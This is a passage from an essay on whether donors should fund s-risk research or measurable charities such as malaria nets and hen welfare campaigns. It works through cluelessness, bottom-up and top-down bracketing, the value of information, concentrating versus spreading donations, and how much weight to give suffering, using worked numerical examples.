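But Δp is a net figure, the chance of preventing the outcome minus the chance of causing it. Suppose the project has a one in 1.25 million chance of making any difference, and that any difference it makes is good with probability q. If q is 51%, the project prevents 16 million units on average, compared with the charity's 100,000, but if q is 49%, it adds 16 million. The project beats the charity only if q is above 50.006% and is worse than doing nothing if q is below 50%, so it does some good but less than the charity only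 within a very narrow range of q.

The stakes are so large that the precise value of b hardly matters. Someone confident that q is above one half should fund the s-risk project even if the hen campaigns turn out to be ten times better than anyone thinks. The formula doesn't help people who lack that confidence.

### Measurable charities have unmeasured effects too

We know that the measured effects of nets are good, but nobody knows what nets do over thousands of years, so they aren't obviously the right choice for a donor in this position. Hilary Greaves raised this problem in 2016 for judging actions by their consequences, and Andreas Mogensen later applied it to a choice between two charities.

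*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) puts numbers on Mogensen's example of a donor choosing between buying malaria nets and granting a wish to a seriously ill child. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future generations get −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they don't. If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%, and the total expected value is 6. If the donor buys nets, population growth might put that chance anywhere between 30% and 80%, so the total expected value is between −60 and 15. Counting only the two children, the nets are better by 9, but this difference is small compared with the 75-point range in the total.

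Animal charities have the same problem. A reader of Clifton's informal overview, also called *Bracketing cluelessness*, calculated that the effect on soil animals of a programme to stun shrimp electrically before slaughter would outweigh the benefit to the shrimp if the programme raised prices enough for people to replace even 0.04% of those shrimp with farmed fish. The reader assumed that an animal's capacity for welfare grows with the square root of its number of neurons, which is a guess, but other assumptions would be no more reliable.

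The parity reply to critics of s-risk work shows that measurability is an advantage for only part of a charity's effects, possibly a small part, but it doesn't show that s-risk work is better. If we are clueless about both, then under the maximality rule we can't rank either above the other, even after counting the lives that bed nets save.

Defenders of s-risk work sometimes go further and say that if effects on the far future matter most, we should at least aim at them. Another reader of Clifton's overview argued along these lines for spreading concern about digital minds, because the intended effect is much larger than any plausible side effect. But public sympathy for digital minds could also help a dangerous AI take over, which would matter as much as anything the campaign hopes to achieve. Trying to improve the far future is worthwhile only if we can predict better than chance whether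 our efforts will help.

### Setting aside what we can't judge

Most people still think the donor should buy the nets. Bracketing is an attempt to explain why, by basing the choice only on consequences we aren't clueless about. In the example, we can't say whether nets are better or worse for future generations, so we set them aside. For the two children, nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1.

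Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of bracketing. In *bottom-up* bracketing, we consider each affected person separately, set aside everyone for whom we can't say which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. In *top-down* bracketing, we find the largest groups whose combined welfare we can compare between the options, and choose an option if none of those groups does worse under it and at least one does better.

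The two versions can disagree. Suppose nobody has any idea how likely it is to rain, and the options affect three people:

| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, rain | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, dry | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, rain | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, dry | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ann does better under A. For Ben, A is better only if the chance of rain is above two-thirds, and for Cat, only if it is below one-third, so we can't say which option is better for either of them. Bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and picks A because it is better for Ann. But whatever the weather, the total is 20 under B and 11 under A. Top-down bracketing picks B, because we can compare the totals for all three people together. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

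Both versions tend to favour near-term causes, because we usually know more about how an action affects people alive today. They count especially against s-risk work, because nearly all the possible victims of an s-risk are in the distant future, whereas preventing a disaster caused by AI might save people who are alive now. In the digital-minds example, the campaign might help or harm the minds in each of the two bad outcomes. Bracketing therefore sets both groups aside, which leaves no reason to run the campaign. If a project almost certainly helps its intended beneficiaries, bracketing doesn't set them aside. Someone who thinks keeping sadists out of power is such a project can accept bracketing and still support it.

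Longtermists could reply that they aren't clueless. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that, on any reasonable probabilities, spending $100 to reduce risks from AI saves more than 0.001 lives in expectation. Kollin and colleagues find this much too confident. They point out that cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and that research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. These examples show that such efforts could backfire, but we would need a further argument to conclude that we can't tell whether they are likely to.

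### Problems with bracketing

Bracketing can fail to settle whether to support even a near-term cause. Clifton considers a campaign to reduce how much meat people eat. It spares farmed animals, but it may leave more land for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. If we can judge the effect on each group but not on the two together, the effect on farmed animals counts for the campaign and the effect on wild animals counts against it. Clifton also points out that saving human lives may lead to more factory farming. A donor who brackets therefore still has to assess these side effects.

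Bracketing also requires us to specify what kind of unit we are setting aside. If the units are people, we may find that nets are good for some future people and bad for others, so we can't set those people aside. If the units are regions of space and time, bracketing gives more guidance, but as Clifton admits, a region of space doesn't seem to matter morally. If we choose the units because they give the answer we wanted, we have no independent reason for that answer.

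Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. In one of Clifton's examples, A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, but in each of those comparisons we can judge the effect on only one beneficiary. When we compare C with A, we can judge the total effect on both beneficiaries, and C wins by at least 6. Kollin and colleagues have rules for choosing from such a circle, and a version for sequences of choices that stops people from making a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Clifton considers that version unfinished because it wasn't designed for someone who might learn something between choices.

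*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), which shared second prize in the 2026 cluelessness competition, defends the version that Kollin and colleagues had rejected. It argues that reasons to help come from individual people. On this view, we should choose A because Ann can object to option B, while neither Ben nor Cat can object to A, given what we know. B's higher total in any weather matters only if we care about totals.

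The essay supports this with an example of infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, with no highest or lowest level. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, the list of welfare levels stays exactly the same, so comparing the lists before and after shows no improvement even though every person has gained.

This is a good reason to keep track of individuals, but Ann's case is harder to accept. Choosing A gives her 1 unit and guarantees that either Ben or Cat misses out on 20. In the judges' comments, published by Aldred and Tremlett, Mogensen suggests giving the name "Twiggy" to whoever would get 20 under B. Option A is then certain to be worse for Twiggy, so Twiggy has an objection to it. The verdict therefore depends on how we identify people, and how to do that is especially unclear for the victims of an s-risk, since our actions affect which of them will ever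 exist.

DiGiovanni saw the essay as a reason to view bottom-up bracketing more favorably, but doubts that the best-motivated versions will give much guidance. DiGiovanni has also said that people who accept bracketing should arguably prioritize near-term causes. These views are compatible, because a theory can support near-term causes in general without showing which ones a donor should fund.

### What information is worth

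A donor who can't tell whether an s-risk project would help might pay someone to find out. The value of information is how much we expect learning something to improve our decision.

Suppose a donor has $1 million. The measurable charity would prevent 100,000 units of suffering with it. An s-risk project would either prevent 500,000 units or cause 500,000, and the two are equally likely, so its expected value is zero and the donor should choose the charity. Now suppose $100,000 of research has a 20% chance of showing which it is. (All these numbers are invented.)

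- There is a 10% chance that the research shows the project helps. The donor then spends the remaining $900,000 on it and prevents 450,000 units.
- Otherwise, the donor gives the $900,000 to the charity and prevents 90,000 units.

The average is 0.1 × 450,000 + 0.9 × 90,000, or 126,000 units, compared with 100,000 without the research. The research is therefore worth buying, even though nine times out of ten the rest of the money still goes to the charity. It stops being worth buying if its chance of giving an answer is below about 5.6%.

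The research also has to be reliable. If its answers are right only 71% of the time, the whole advantage disappears, because wrong answers sometimes lead the donor to fund a harmful project. This is a demanding standard in a field where researchers get little feedback. It is easier to meet on a narrow question, such as whether competitive training makes a model spiteful, than on the total effect of a social movement.

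The same reasoning limits how much research is worth funding. Once people have answered the easier questions, the next $100,000 is less likely to change anyone's decision, and when its chance of giving an answer falls below 5.6%, the money does more good at the charity. So a donor can think that funding a few more s-risk researchers would be an excellent use of money without thinking that s-risks should be the world's top priority. This fits the view of 80,000 Hours that it is particularly important for people to understand the subject well before they try to achieve anything substantive in it.

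Research is worth more when more money depends on the result. If $100 million depended on the answer, and the project could use the whole amount without diminishing returns, a 0.05% chance of getting an answer would be enough to justify the research. Research that nobody will act on is worth nothing in this sense.

Donors who use bracketing may undervalue such research. If they set aside everyone in the far future, they may also set aside the benefit of learning how to help those people. One reader of Clifton's overview objected that people who bracket could therefore stay ignorant about the problems with the highest stakes. Clifton agrees that the theory doesn't yet include a rule for when to gather information that would change what we bracket.

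### Spreading money or concentrating it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next $1 million for s-risk research produces 3 units of value, and that each further million produces half as much as the one before because there are few good researchers to hire. Malaria nets produce 1 unit per million, however much anyone spends. A donor with $1 million should give all of it to s-risk research. A donor with $100 million should give $2 million to research and $98 million to nets, because the third million for research would produce only 0.75 units. The two donors have the same values and beliefs, but only the larger one should fund both. If the first million for research produced 0.9 units, neither donor should fund it.

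Small donors have good reason to concentrate on one cause. Investors diversify to protect themselves from losses, but a child with malaria gains nothing when a donor also supports two other causes. The same is true of most careers, since someone who splits their time between s-risks and malaria may never become very good at either.

The case for spreading money is much stronger for large funders. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, recently raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and provided $212 million of the malaria grant. The $400,000 the Center on Long-Term Risk was seeking is 0.04% of that $1 billion budget. A funder of this size could pay for s-risk research and hardly change its malaria work, although about 97 more people would die if the money were taken from spending on nets.

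Large funders may also spread their money across causes because they doubt their moral views. A donor who isn't sure whether hens or digital minds matter could multiply the good each cause would do by the probability that its beneficiaries matter, which usually favors a single cause. This requires measuring a child's life, a hen's pain and a simulated mind's torment on one scale. Donors who think no such scale exists have a reason to divide their money, though the exact shares will be somewhat arbitrary.

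### How much weight to give suffering

Nets mostly prevent deaths, whereas hen campaigns and s-risk work mostly prevent suffering. The comparison therefore depends on how much someone cares about suffering relative to happy years of life. The table uses the earlier example, in which the s-risk project costs $1 million and S is 10^15. The values for nets and hens are in units per dollar. The 0.01 for nets is close to the estimate in DALYs, and the other inputs are invented.

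| Moral view | Nets | Hen campaigns | Reduction in probability needed to beat the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost years of life and suffering both count | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| The same, but hens don't count | 0.01 | 0 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Only suffering counts | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Only suffering counts, and torment counts 100 times as much | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 in a trillion |

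People who care only about suffering have less reason to buy nets or to prevent extinction for the sake of happy future lives. But this alone doesn't strengthen the case for s-risk work over hen campaigns, because giving suffering more weight raises b and S by the same factor, which cancels out. A donor who cares mainly about suffering could reasonably give everything to hen campaigns.

S-risk work compares better with hen campaigns only if the worst suffering counts disproportionately, as it does for people who think no number of mild pains is as bad as torture, or if hens don't count. But someone who dismisses hens will probably also doubt that digital minds count. If those doubts cut S by 99%, the required reduction rises to one in a billion, which is harder to achieve than the reduction required if hens count.

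On all of these views, q must still be above one half, because giving torment more weight increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.
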